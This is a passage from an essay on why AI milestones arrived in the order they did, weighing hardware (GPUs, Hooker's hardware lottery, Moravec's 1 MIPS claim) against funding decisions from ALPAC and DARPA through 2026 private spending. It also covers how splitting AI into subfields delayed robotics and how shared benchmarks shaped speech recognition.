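Better ideas alone removed about 60% of the errors without making the network larger or slower to use. They made training almost four times as long, which would have meant about twelve days in 1989. Extra images alone cut the errors from 82 to 54. The difference between 32 and 24 errors could be partly luck, and Karpathy chose his changes knowing that they had worked for others. Still, dropout would have helped in 1989, and people didn't discover it until 2012.

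Slow computers may be one reason progress took so long. Karpathy could try an idea in minutes, but running ten twelve-day experiments on the Sun workstation would have taken four months.

He also ran out of improvements, because many later inventions help only in much larger networks. A miniature transformer did worse than the old design. He concluded that further large gains would have required a bigger network and, in 1989, eventually a bigger computer.

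Missing ideas and lost support may well have delayed the reading of digits by ten years or more. The Sun ran at roughly 10 MIPS. According to Hanson's summary of Moravec's argument, AI researchers had about 1 MIPS in 1960 and still had about 1 MIPS in 1990. At that speed, LeCun's network would have taken about a month to train, which a well-funded group in the mid-1970s could probably have managed if it had known the method. Naming objects in photographs, however, needed far more calculation.

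### Why graphics chips helped

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on hardware. She defines a hardware lottery as a case where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost out for decades before succeeding.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, and processing one example takes a million multiplications, plus the additions that combine their results. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a machine with a million multipliers could do them all at once.

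An ordinary processor does only a few calculations at a time. It suits programs made of varied instructions in which each step depends on the last, and much of its circuitry controls which instruction runs next. It also has to fetch each of a neural network's weights from memory through a narrow channel. If it uses each weight once and then fetches another, it spends much of its time waiting. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

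Graphics chips, or GPUs, have hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units because a video game needs similar calculations for every point on the screen. They also have a much wider channel to memory than ordinary processors do. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs with 512 units each, processing 128 photographs at a time so that each weight fetched from memory could be used for many photographs. Processing many images at once makes a big difference. When Karpathy ran the 1989 network on a powerful modern GPU, it ran more slowly than on his laptop, because the network was tiny and he fed it one image at a time. He thought that using all the images at once would make it about 100 times faster.

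Early papers reported that GPUs made training much faster. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor, which cut the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland reported speed-ups of up to about 50 times in 2010, and of 10 to 60 times for convolutional networks in 2011. Intel, which sells ordinary processors, responded to such claims in 2010 by comparing the two kinds of chip on 14 common calculations, which did not include AlexNet-style training. After its researchers tuned the programs for both chips, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average.

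Hooker's most striking example comes from Google, which in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. She writes that researchers solved the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. That seems to describe one computer, and according to the 2013 paper they needed three, but three computers with twelve GPUs in total still cost far less than Google's system. Google had shown that a rich company could train a large network without GPUs, so the main effect of GPUs was to make this affordable for three people at a university.

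She goes too far in saying that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun's group did it in 1989. They used Lisp for that network, which complicates her argument that Lisp and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited logic and made neural networks cumbersome to write. However, they had to build their own neural network simulator first.

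### Slow machines and unsuitable machines

We can estimate how much of the delay came from machines being slow, which held back work on every problem, and how much came from machines being poorly suited to neural networks.

By Karpathy's figures, training the 1989 network took about 3 × 10¹⁰ multiplications. Training AlexNet took about 2 × 10¹⁷, around seven million times as many, which would have taken the Sun workstation nearly 60,000 years. AlexNet was trained in five to six days, which required a machine about 3.5 million times faster than the Sun. That is nearly 22 doublings in speed. At one doubling every eighteen months, such a machine would have arrived in about 2022.

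AlexNet came ten years sooner. At that rate, ten years brings about a 100-fold improvement, and two GPUs that were each up to 60 times faster than an ordinary processor would provide up to a 120-fold one. These figures are too rough to justify such a close match, but they suggest that GPUs supplied up to seven of the 22 doublings. If Intel's figure applied to neural networks too, GPUs supplied only about two. In either case, the general slowness of computers caused more of the delay than their poor fit with neural networks did.

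The arrival of suitable chips was also less of an accident than it looks. Hooker calls it a "hardware fluke" because the chips' designers had games in mind, but *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) connects it with a physical limit. For decades, transistors had used proportionately less power as they shrank. When that stopped, chipmakers could no longer rely on making a single processor faster and had to do more calculations in parallel. Parallel chips that suited neural networks would have come even without video games, though probably later.

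### Machines built for AI

People tried to build parallel machines for AI much earlier. Moravec told Hanson that robotics programs had wasted decades of effort on cheap special-purpose computers for vision. Each took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

The Connection Machine was an especially big attempt. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto it, but the program ran only about twice as fast as on his desktop computer. He concluded that two desktop computers would have been better and cheaper. He said that other users had the same experience and that the machines got very little use. The manufacturer, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended.

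The Connection Machine seems to have suited neural networks better than Hooker suggests by counting it among the computers that suited only logic programming. Xiru Zhang and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported in 1989 that a full-size machine, with 65,536 processors, could run backpropagation at about 180 million connections a second, compared with roughly 40,000 on LeCun's Sun. Neural networks needed only simple exchanges between neighbouring processors, while Moravec's program needed more complicated communication. But a full-size machine cost millions of dollars and would still have taken more than a decade to train AlexNet.

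Some engineers built chips for neural networks alone. One from Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s read 1,000 handwritten characters a second, with about the same error rate as a more precise simulation. Hooker says such chips were promising but short-lived, because every new version was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that, for neural networks to succeed twenty years earlier, engineers could have made the hardware, but it would have used more silicon than anyone could afford. Early computers saved silicon by reusing one small arithmetic unit for everything.

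### Why a delay affects the order

Someone could object that none of this matters in the long run, because neural networks were the better method for these problems and the lottery only delayed their success.

Delaying one method holds back only the problems that depend on it. Programs reached milestones in chess, checkers and the *Jeopardy!* quiz by other methods while neural networks were delayed. There was no comparable alternative for recognizing what photographs show, and in 2012 the best older methods still got about a quarter of them wrong.

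Translation was somewhere in between. Saphra and colleagues describe how researchers added a neural network to a translation program in 2006, and how the idea gained little ground for almost a decade. A design from 1997 used one network to read the sentence and another to write the translation, and others revived it in 2013, once GPUs were available. Within about two years neural systems were sweeping the annual contests, and Google Translate switched in 2016. Before neural systems took over, weaker programs that counted phrases in huge collections of text had already made translation useful to millions of people, whereas nothing as useful existed for photographs.

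Neural networks would have needed about 4,000 times more computing power than they had in 1997 for photo recognition to be solved before chess. Chips built for neural networks would have closed most of that gap if they had achieved the 3,000-fold gain that Deep Blue's chips brought to chess, but the GPU results make so large a gain unlikely. Nobody had a million labelled photographs in 1997 either. Solving photo recognition first would have taken early investment in both chips and data, by people who had good reason to doubt neural networks.

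### Transformers and today's chips

The chips of the 2020s may be favouring transformers in the same way. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, warns that if chip design overwhelmingly favours transformers, researchers may neglect methods that would be better in the long run. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, while AI methods can change within weeks, so designers build for methods that are already popular. Hooker cites capsule networks, a proposed improvement on convolution that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips.

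Transformers suit these chips because, during training, they process all the words of a passage at once, mostly through large matrix multiplications, whereas the older LSTM has to finish each word before starting the next. Transformers also needed far fewer calculations than LSTMs at large sizes in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues. Chips may have influenced that result indirectly, since researchers have had little reason to learn how to scale up a design that runs slowly.

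Yazdanbakhsh's example of a neglected method is text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing word by word. This seems a poor example, because refining many words at once suits a GPU well. In 2025 the start-up Inception reported that its diffusion models produced over 1,000 word-pieces a second on a single Nvidia chip. Those models also use transformers.

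A better example is Mamba, a language model design that, like the LSTM, keeps a running summary of the text. Its first version, from 2023, made little use of the matrix multiplication circuits on GPUs. In 2024 its inventors, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, restricted the design so that it could use these circuits, which made its central layer two to eight times faster. The method had to be adapted to the chips, but it remained viable. By late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear were using running summaries in three of every four layers and the transformer's full attention in the fourth. Hardware held this method back much less than it had held back neural networks in 1989.

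These chips could still affect the order if some unsolved problem needs a method they run badly. Household robots may be an example. A robot has to respond to one scene at a time rather than wait to collect 128, so it may benefit much less from a chip that works best on large batches. This is speculative, and many of the leading robot programs also use transformers.

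## What funders paid for

Funders have some influence over which problems are solved first, because someone has to pay for chips, training runs and robots before anyone knows whether they will work. They can offer money for work on a chosen problem, support a small group through years without results, or buy it a far better computer than other researchers have. They can also stop paying, which may matter most. In the simple threshold model of computing power, a problem with no budget is never solved, while doubling a problem's budget brings the solution forward by only a year.

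Machine translation is a good test. American agencies paid for it early and then stopped, and it eventually worked well by quite different methods.

### The case against machine translation

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, director of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division, wrote to some 30 acquaintances suggesting that the new electronic computers might translate between languages. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls the memorandum probably the most influential publication in the early days of machine translation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded about a decade of research, mainly on Russian. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English.

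Ten years later the three agencies wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee looked first at demand and found that the government already had more translators than it needed. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) also compared prices. One government service supplied human translations for $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for human-corrected machine output. When readers of physics papers used uncorrected output, they worked 21% more slowly than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

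ALPAC still supported computer research on language, and Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it at four or five centres. That was more than the agencies had been spending on translation, which ALPAC put at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American translation research received nearer $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total included foreign grants, other linguistics and probably a lot of computer equipment. He also thinks the committee made the programs look unfairly bad by comparing their output on ordinary scientific text with translations of the sentences hand-picked for the 1954 demonstration.

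According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the field almost shameful. But funding had started to decline before the report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been losing hope and reducing their funds for four or five years. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Work continued after the report at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

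It is unclear whether the old methods, which relied on dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand, would have worked with more money. R. Ross Macdonald, who ran the Georgetown project, told Nelson that "freely usable" translation was four or five years away at most. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee that it would need basic knowledge nobody had, and that nobody knew when it would be achieved.

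More money for rule-based translation after 1966 would probably have brought rough translations to more people sooner, without making them fluent. Between 16 and 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory regularly used uncorrected machine translations, which cost no less than human ones but arrived sooner. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, built a successor called Systran. The US Air Force adopted it in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976, and in 1997 it became the first free translation service that many people used on the web. Its output was good enough to get the gist of a page. The European Community also spent ten years and tens of millions of pounds on Eurotra, a much more ambitious rule-based system for all its official languages, but never got a program that its translators could use.

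### Translation by counting

The approach that revived the field came from IBM's speech recognition group. Given a French sentence *F*, their program looked for the English sentence *E* that most probably lay behind it. By a standard rule of probability, this is the *E* with the largest value of

P(*E*) × P(*F* | *E*).

P(*E*) is the probability of somebody writing *E* in English, so it is higher for readable English. P(*F* | *E*) is the probability of a translator turning *E* into *F*, so it is higher when the English matches the French.

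Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, estimated the first term by counting pairs of neighbouring words in English text. For the second they used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both English and French. The program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these probabilities to estimate which words corresponded in each pair of sentences, counted the correspondences to get better probabilities, and repeated the process. It learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and that "hear" most often becomes *bravo*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

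Weaver had suggested using statistics in 1949, and Wilks (1993) mentions a 1956 article that proposed it again but reported virtually no experiments. Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

They seem to have been right about the computers. Their program had a vocabulary of 9,000 words in each language, so it had to keep track of 81 million possible word pairs. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), Robert Mercer recalls that the CDC 6600, a leading supercomputer of the 1960s, could hold 256,000 numbers in memory. That is about one number for every 300 pairs. Even with only 1,000 words in each language, there would have been a million pairs, four times as many as would fit.

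Text would have been easier to get. The experiment used about 800,000 words in each language, which would have cost about $13,000 to translate in 1966, at $16 per 1,000 words. Typing it into a computer was also practical. Mercer remembers a couple of typists entering about a million words of children's books for the speech group. A funder could easily have afforded this in 1966, but had little reason to buy the text because computers of the time couldn't have used it.

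So the cut probably did the statistical method little harm in its first ten years. The later delay is harder to explain by computing hardware alone. Mercer joined the speech group in 1972, when it already treated speech recognition as a probability problem, but he and his colleagues did not try the approach on translation until about 1987. They started while their boss, Fred Jelinek, was on holiday, and told him by telephone that everything was on schedule. When they submitted their first paper, a reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that by 1950 everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken.

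If the reviewer's date is roughly right, researchers had turned against statistics well before ALPAC existed. Research continued in Europe and Japan after 1966 but didn't produce statistical translation before IBM did, although Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University suggested in 1984 that programs could translate by analogy with stored examples. The cut may have delayed good translation by a few years by keeping people out of an unfashionable subject, but a delay of twenty years seems unlikely.

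Money mattered more once the method existed. IBM was doing badly in the late 1980s, and its head of computer science considered translation a luxury. The program took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. A three-year contract from DARPA kept the work going, and the agency's manager, Charles Wayne, insisted that the group write up its mathematics. Brown and Mercer say this is why they wrote their 1993 paper. That year they left for a hedge fund that offered 50% more pay. Others could rebuild the method from the paper, and a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins in 1999 produced free software for it.

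Neural networks took over translation around 2016, again with help from patient funding. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small circle of neural network researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton. Another member, Yoshua Bengio, worked in Montreal, where in 2014 his group published an influential method for making a translation program draw on the most relevant words of the original. In March 2018 Microsoft claimed that its program translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Other researchers then showed that readers of whole documents preferred the professional translations. By Microsoft's generous standard, translation was solved after transcribing telephone calls and before generating fluent text.

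Machine translation might still have come before fluent essay writing even if funders had abandoned it. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and tested it mainly on translation. Without translation research, fluent essays might also have taken longer to achieve.

### Robots and national programmes

A more promising case of money changing the order began in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but harshly criticized the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. He argued that programs that worked in tiny artificial worlds failed in larger ones because the number of possibilities multiplied with every step. Afterwards, only a few British universities continued substantial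 AI research.

According to the National Research Council, the effects reached the United States. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA then shifted money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose. In 1969, Congress had already restricted the department to research of direct military use. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey, was among those that lost funding.

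Here funders did move money from one problem to others, and household robots are the only milestone in the table not yet reached. But Japan did not make the same choice. Waseda University in Tokyo completed a walking humanoid robot in 1973, and Honda worked on humanoids for some three decades from 1986. Honda's best-known model, ASIMO, could run and pour a drink, but no one used it for housework. The cuts may have delayed robotics by some years, but steady funding in Japan did not produce a robot that could do household chores.

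In the 1980s governments funded AI generously again, largely because they feared competition from one another. Japan's Fifth Generation project came first, and the United States and Britain announced programmes partly in response.

| Programme | Money | What it paid for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | About $400 million | Parallel computers for programs written as logical rules | Fast experimental machines that hardly anyone bought |
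| Strategic Computing, United States, from 1983 | $1 billion planned over ten years | A pilot's assistant, a self-driving army vehicle and a system for managing air battles | Contractors struggled to meet the main milestones |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983–88 | £350 million, part of it from companies | Chips, software and programs containing expert knowledge | Trained researchers but few successful products |

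Strategic Computing supplied about $435 million in its first five years, or 42% of all federal spending on AI, according to the National Research Council. With the programme, total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Over half of the programme's money went to industry, and makers of specialised AI computers grew up around it, then collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. DARPA also resumed large-scale speech research under the programme, with better results.

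The Japanese planners hoped for translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, but neither they nor anyone else achieved it at the time. Because the three countries were watching one another, they all put a lot of money into expert knowledge and logical rules, and none invested mainly in neural networks. The three programmes shared so many assumptions that we can't tell from them what a very different choice would have produced.

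DARPA funded self-driving vehicles in two separate periods. Under Strategic Computing, an army vehicle the size of a small lorry followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace in 1985. DARPA gave up on the vehicle a few years later. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert. The best vehicle drove just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished the course. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

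DARPA spent far less on its second attempt at driving than on its first and achieved more, because computers, laser sensors and satellite positioning had improved. In the 1980s, its funding could not get driving solved before chess. By 2004, a good self-driving car was nearly possible, and a modest prize attracted the people to finish the work. Without Google's later funding, driving might well have come even longer after fluent text, which arrived only five months before Waymo's public service.

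### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Funders also affected the order through the computers they bought. Moravec claimed that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, although computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. In his account, this happened because the field kept spending less on each machine. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives prices of $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

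In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) blames shrinking budgets and a growing number of research groups for the lack of growth in the computing power available to each AI program before 1990. He explains that spreading the money over more machines absorbed the gains in efficiency. After 1990 there were no cheaper machines worth moving to, so the power available to each program began to grow.

The budgets explain only part of this. The National Research Council says that DARPA funding for the main AI laboratories hardly fell after 1969, even as its conditions tightened, and federal funding more than doubled between 1984 and 1988. Moravec himself says that funding improved in the early 1980s while the number of groups grew. For the 1980s, growth in the number of researchers and machines is therefore a better explanation than a shortage of money.

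He also told Hanson that AI could never have afforded a supercomputer, even by pooling "the few millions spent on it over decades". This can't be right for the 1980s. Federal agencies spent $106 million on AI in 1984, when a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers in the world, cost about $15 million. The agencies could have bought one or two for AI by funding fewer people and projects.

The freeze may be partly an illusion. Dozens of people often shared a computer in the 1970s, while many researchers in the late 1980s had one to themselves. If twenty people used a 1-MIPS machine at once, each got about a twentieth of a MIPS. A personal workstation of the same speed was a large improvement for them, even though a program running alone overnight ran no faster on it.

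Chess escaped the shortage of computers, which would have delayed all problems without changing their order if it had affected them equally. From 1960 onwards, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent chess programmers machines or gave them other help, because a winning program brought a company millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Moravec told Hanson that Control Data and Cray lent machines they were testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories, so the loans may have cost little. Moravec suspected that oil exploration and intelligence work had similar advantages, since success in those fields paid for the computers.

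Deep Blue's 6,000-fold lead over a typical AI program equals 12 to 13 years of progress at one doubling a year. Most of that lead came from its special chess chips. Designing them required funding, and no company was funding similar chips for photographs.

### Ten researchers or a thousand

Funders could have given all the computers to a few people, a scheme Hanson raised. Moravec considered taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the rest. Each remaining site would have 100 times the power, an advantage of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by Moravec's own logic this would still be worth doing. A tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much, an advantage of just over three years.

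Moravec's later model, in which 1,000 researchers succeed in year 20 and ten succeed in year 14, understates the case for pooling. He assumed that a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, so 1,000 of each cost $200 million a year. When he removed researchers from the model, he gave their computers to the others but left their salaries unspent. The table shows the time to reach 100 million MIPS with his spending and with the whole budget.

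| Researchers | Moravec's annual spending | Years needed | Years needed with all $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 million | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 500 | $150 million | 18.9 | 18.3 |
| 125 | $112.5 million | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| 10 | $101 million | 13.3 | 12.3 |

Rounding the third column up gives Moravec's dates. With the whole budget, each of the ten researchers has a machine costing $19.9 million a year, and they have enough power in year 13 instead of year 14.

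They also have to make all the discoveries. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, and ten people working for 13 years put in 130. Hanson wanted a production function, which is a formula for how quickly research succeeds given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Neither of them wrote one down, but a common form in economics would be

rate of discovery = *R*ᵅ × *P*ᵝ,

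where *R* is the number of researchers and *P* is the power of each one's machine. If α is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is lower, they increasingly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much faster machines help.

If we ignore salaries, a fixed budget makes *P* proportional to 1/*R* and the rate of discovery proportional to *R*⁽ᵅ⁻ᵝ⁾. A few people with large machines then make more discoveries if β is larger than α, and many people with small machines make more if α is larger. Salaries make large teams less attractive. With α at 1, β at ½ and Moravec's costs, the best number of people is exactly 1,000. Ten people with the same budget would make discoveries at about a seventh of the rate that 1,000 would.

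These exponents probably differ between problems, and if they do, pooling can change the order in which the problems are solved. Pooling should help most where researchers learn a lot from a few very large experiments, as they do with language models, and least where progress needs many separate attempts, as is perhaps true of robots that must cope with thousands of kinds of household object.

### Private spending up to 2026

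Since about 2019, private companies have been running something close to Hanson's experiment. A handful of laboratories now have far larger computers than any university. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies plan to invest 77% more than the $410 billion they invested the year before. This includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services as well as data centres for AI. Even so, at the planned rate the companies would take less than two days to spend what DARPA planned to spend in ten years, which was a billion dollars, or a little over $3 billion in today's money.

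A 77% increase in spending is less than one doubling, so it would do little to the order if every problem got its share. But the spending favours work that a program can do inside a data centre and that customers will pay for straight away, such as writing software. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that the company's annualised sales had reached that level by the end of July, and programmers are among its most important customers. A new version of a language model can reach millions of users within a day, while a robotics company has to build and repair its machines and send people into homes to collect data. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised over $1 billion, an exceptional amount for a company making humanoid robots.

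The clearest evidence that funding had an effect comes from the size of training runs. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computation as GPT-3, but the rated speed of the chips OpenAI used for it was only about 2.5 times higher. The remaining factor of 27 came mostly from using more chips for longer, which costs money. Hardware progress, at one doubling every eighteen months, would have taken about seven years to provide that factor, and OpenAI achieved it in less than three. AI surely learned to write fluent text, and later to solve competition mathematics, sooner than it would have on flat budgets.

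Showing that this changed the order would also require knowing which problems lost funding. Robotics is the most likely candidate. OpenAI's robotics team solved a Rubik's cube with a mechanical hand in 2019, but by 2021 the company had disbanded the team to concentrate on other work. In early 2023, when Google was rushing to respond to ChatGPT, its parent company Alphabet closed Everyday Robots during a round of cuts. Everyday Robots' machines had been wiping tables in company cafés.

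These decisions moved money and people away from work very like household chores. They may have made progress on chores lag behind progress on competition mathematics, though the gap probably existed already. OpenAI said that progress was faster where there was plenty of data, and robots had very little. If so, the company was following the order in which problems were becoming solvable, and then reinforcing it. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes came after investors had returned to robots, but the language and vision models that had received so much of the money had improved enormously in the meantime.

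## Dividing AI into separate problems

OpenAI and Alphabet could close their robotics teams and keep their language teams because researchers had long studied robots and language as separate subjects. The early divisions in AI were between schools of thought. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field based on 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers, describes three of these schools. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate how people think, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to come from many limited modules working together. McCarthy later admitted that the groups tended to keep "separate empires".

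Researchers divided AI into separate problems partly for convenience. In 1966 Seymour Papert asked a group of MIT students to build much of a visual system in one summer, and he chose the task partly because they could work on its pieces separately. The way DARPA managed its funding also contributed. From 1969 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, turned its support for AI into a formal programme with subprogrammes. According to the National Research Council, this brought closer scrutiny and more demand for tangible results. By the mid-1980s, speech, vision and robotics researchers each had their own annual conferences.

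A subfield can have its own budget and its own measure of progress. Work that combines subfields is harder to fund and publish. A vision researcher can write a paper about recognizing cups and a robotics researcher can write one about moving an arm, but neither has much reason to build a machine that finds a cup and puts it away. Brundage mentions a common claim of the time that the subfields were advancing rapidly while integrated systems lagged behind. He points out that having one program with impressive language and another with impressive vision doesn't mean anyone can combine them to do a job that needs both.

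Suppose a robot does a chore in five stages, each handled by a program from a different subfield that succeeds 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the robot completes the chore in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its attempts. For it to complete 90%, each program must succeed about 98% of the time. Researchers in all five subfields could therefore report good results for years while the robot remained too unreliable to use.

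Nine of the eleven milestones reached so far fall mainly within one subfield or one game. The exceptions are quiz questions and driving, and in both cases a single company took responsibility for the whole system. Household chores combine the most subfields and are still unsolved. This fits the idea that dividing AI into subfields delays problems that combine them, but the evidence is weak because seeing and moving may be harder for computers anyway.

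### Brooks's objection

Simon gave the classic argument for dividing problems in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. His example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who has to guess the whole combination needs, on average, half of 100¹⁰ tries, or 5 × 10¹⁹. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. This works because every dial gives its own signal and its right setting doesn't depend on the other dials.

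Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI researchers had divided intelligence in the wrong places. They usually had one program describe the scene, another reason about the description and a third carry out the plan. Researchers working on reasoning wrote the descriptions themselves. For example, they might ask a program to work out how a hungry person could reach a banana, and give it a few facts, such as that people can stand on chairs. Brooks objected that the researchers had already done the hard part by picking out the few facts that mattered from everything in the room. He doubted that vision programs would ever produce such tidy descriptions, so the reasoning programs might be solving a problem that no real robot would have.

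Brooks proposed dividing AI by activity instead. Each layer of his robots connected sensors directly to motors and worked by itself in the real world. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places, overriding the wandering when necessary. The robots mostly looked at their surroundings again instead of consulting a stored description of them. One of the robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from MIT offices.

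Under Brooks's plan, simple household robots should have come early and abstract reasoning late, and to some extent this happened. iRobot, a company he co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, more than twelve years before Microsoft's photograph result. But nobody extended his layers to folding laundry or making beds, and in 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map. Dividing the work differently allowed one narrow chore to be automated earlier, but it doesn't seem to have been enough for the others.

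### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is the best case for studying these effects, because DARPA paid for it first without an agreed test and later with one.

In 1969 John Pierce, who had led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. Koch and Peterson report that he compared its appeal to funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline" and wanted work that would yield "simple, clear, sure knowledge". Bell Laboratories, where he was an executive, did little speech recognition research until he left in 1971.

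In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a program that understood 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the goal. It stored all the sentences its grammar allowed as paths through one large network of sounds, and followed only the most promising paths as it processed speech. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme, Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95% of sentences in a test with five speakers. Its grammar left an average of 33 possible words at each point. HWIM, a rival system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), had nearly 200 and understood only 44% of its sentences. The two systems had different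 subjects and grammars, so these scores could not show which method was better.

The National Research Council says the programme had not settled the details of testing when it began. Some DARPA managers concluded that it had failed, although Harpy may have exceeded the programme's targets. The agency cancelled the planned second five years and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

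In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in which each team would run its program on the same recordings, which none had heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of its modern form as a defined problem, a dataset with separate training and test portions, a score, and a public ranking.

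The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

If someone says "recognize speech" and the program types "wreck a nice beach", the transcript has two wrong words and two extra ones. Only two words were spoken, so the error rate is 200%. The score counts every word equally, but it gives all teams the same target.

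Charles Wayne, who later supported IBM's translation research, ran the first competition in 1987. The two entries were a system from Carnegie Mellon that used rules written by experts and one from BBN that used a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, which are roughly the parts of each sound. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given noise and to follow another state. The hidden Markov model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams competed.

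| Year | Program and task | Vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Bell Laboratories' machine for spoken digits, adjusted to one speaker | 10 | 1–3% of digits |
| 1976 | Harpy, five speakers | 1,011 | 5% of sentences |
| 1990 | Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, any speaker, on a shared DARPA test | 997 | 6% of words with a grammar, 29% without |
| 1997 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, dictation by one user | 23,000 | No comparable figure |
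| 2011 | Microsoft, telephone conversations | Unrestricted | 18.5% of words |
| 2016 | Microsoft, telephone conversations | Unrestricted | 5.9% of words |

The Sphinx results show why an agreed test matters. The same program made almost five times as many errors without a grammar that narrowed the choice to about 60 likely words.

### Tests or faster machines?

Faster computers help to explain why hidden Markov models had become good enough to win in 1987. James and Janet Baker had used these models at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s. After they moved to IBM, their program with a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe. Faster computers cannot easily explain which team won, because both had access to the machines of the time.

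If the sentence lasted four seconds, the program was 900 times too slow and needed almost ten doublings in speed to keep up. At eighteen months per doubling, a similar class of machine would have kept up with speech about fifteen years later, in the early 1990s. The Bakers had founded Dragon Systems by then. According to the National Research Council, they realized in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation, and built a new team to develop it. Their 1997 product had 23 times the vocabulary and ran on a desktop computer instead of a mainframe, so better methods must have helped too.

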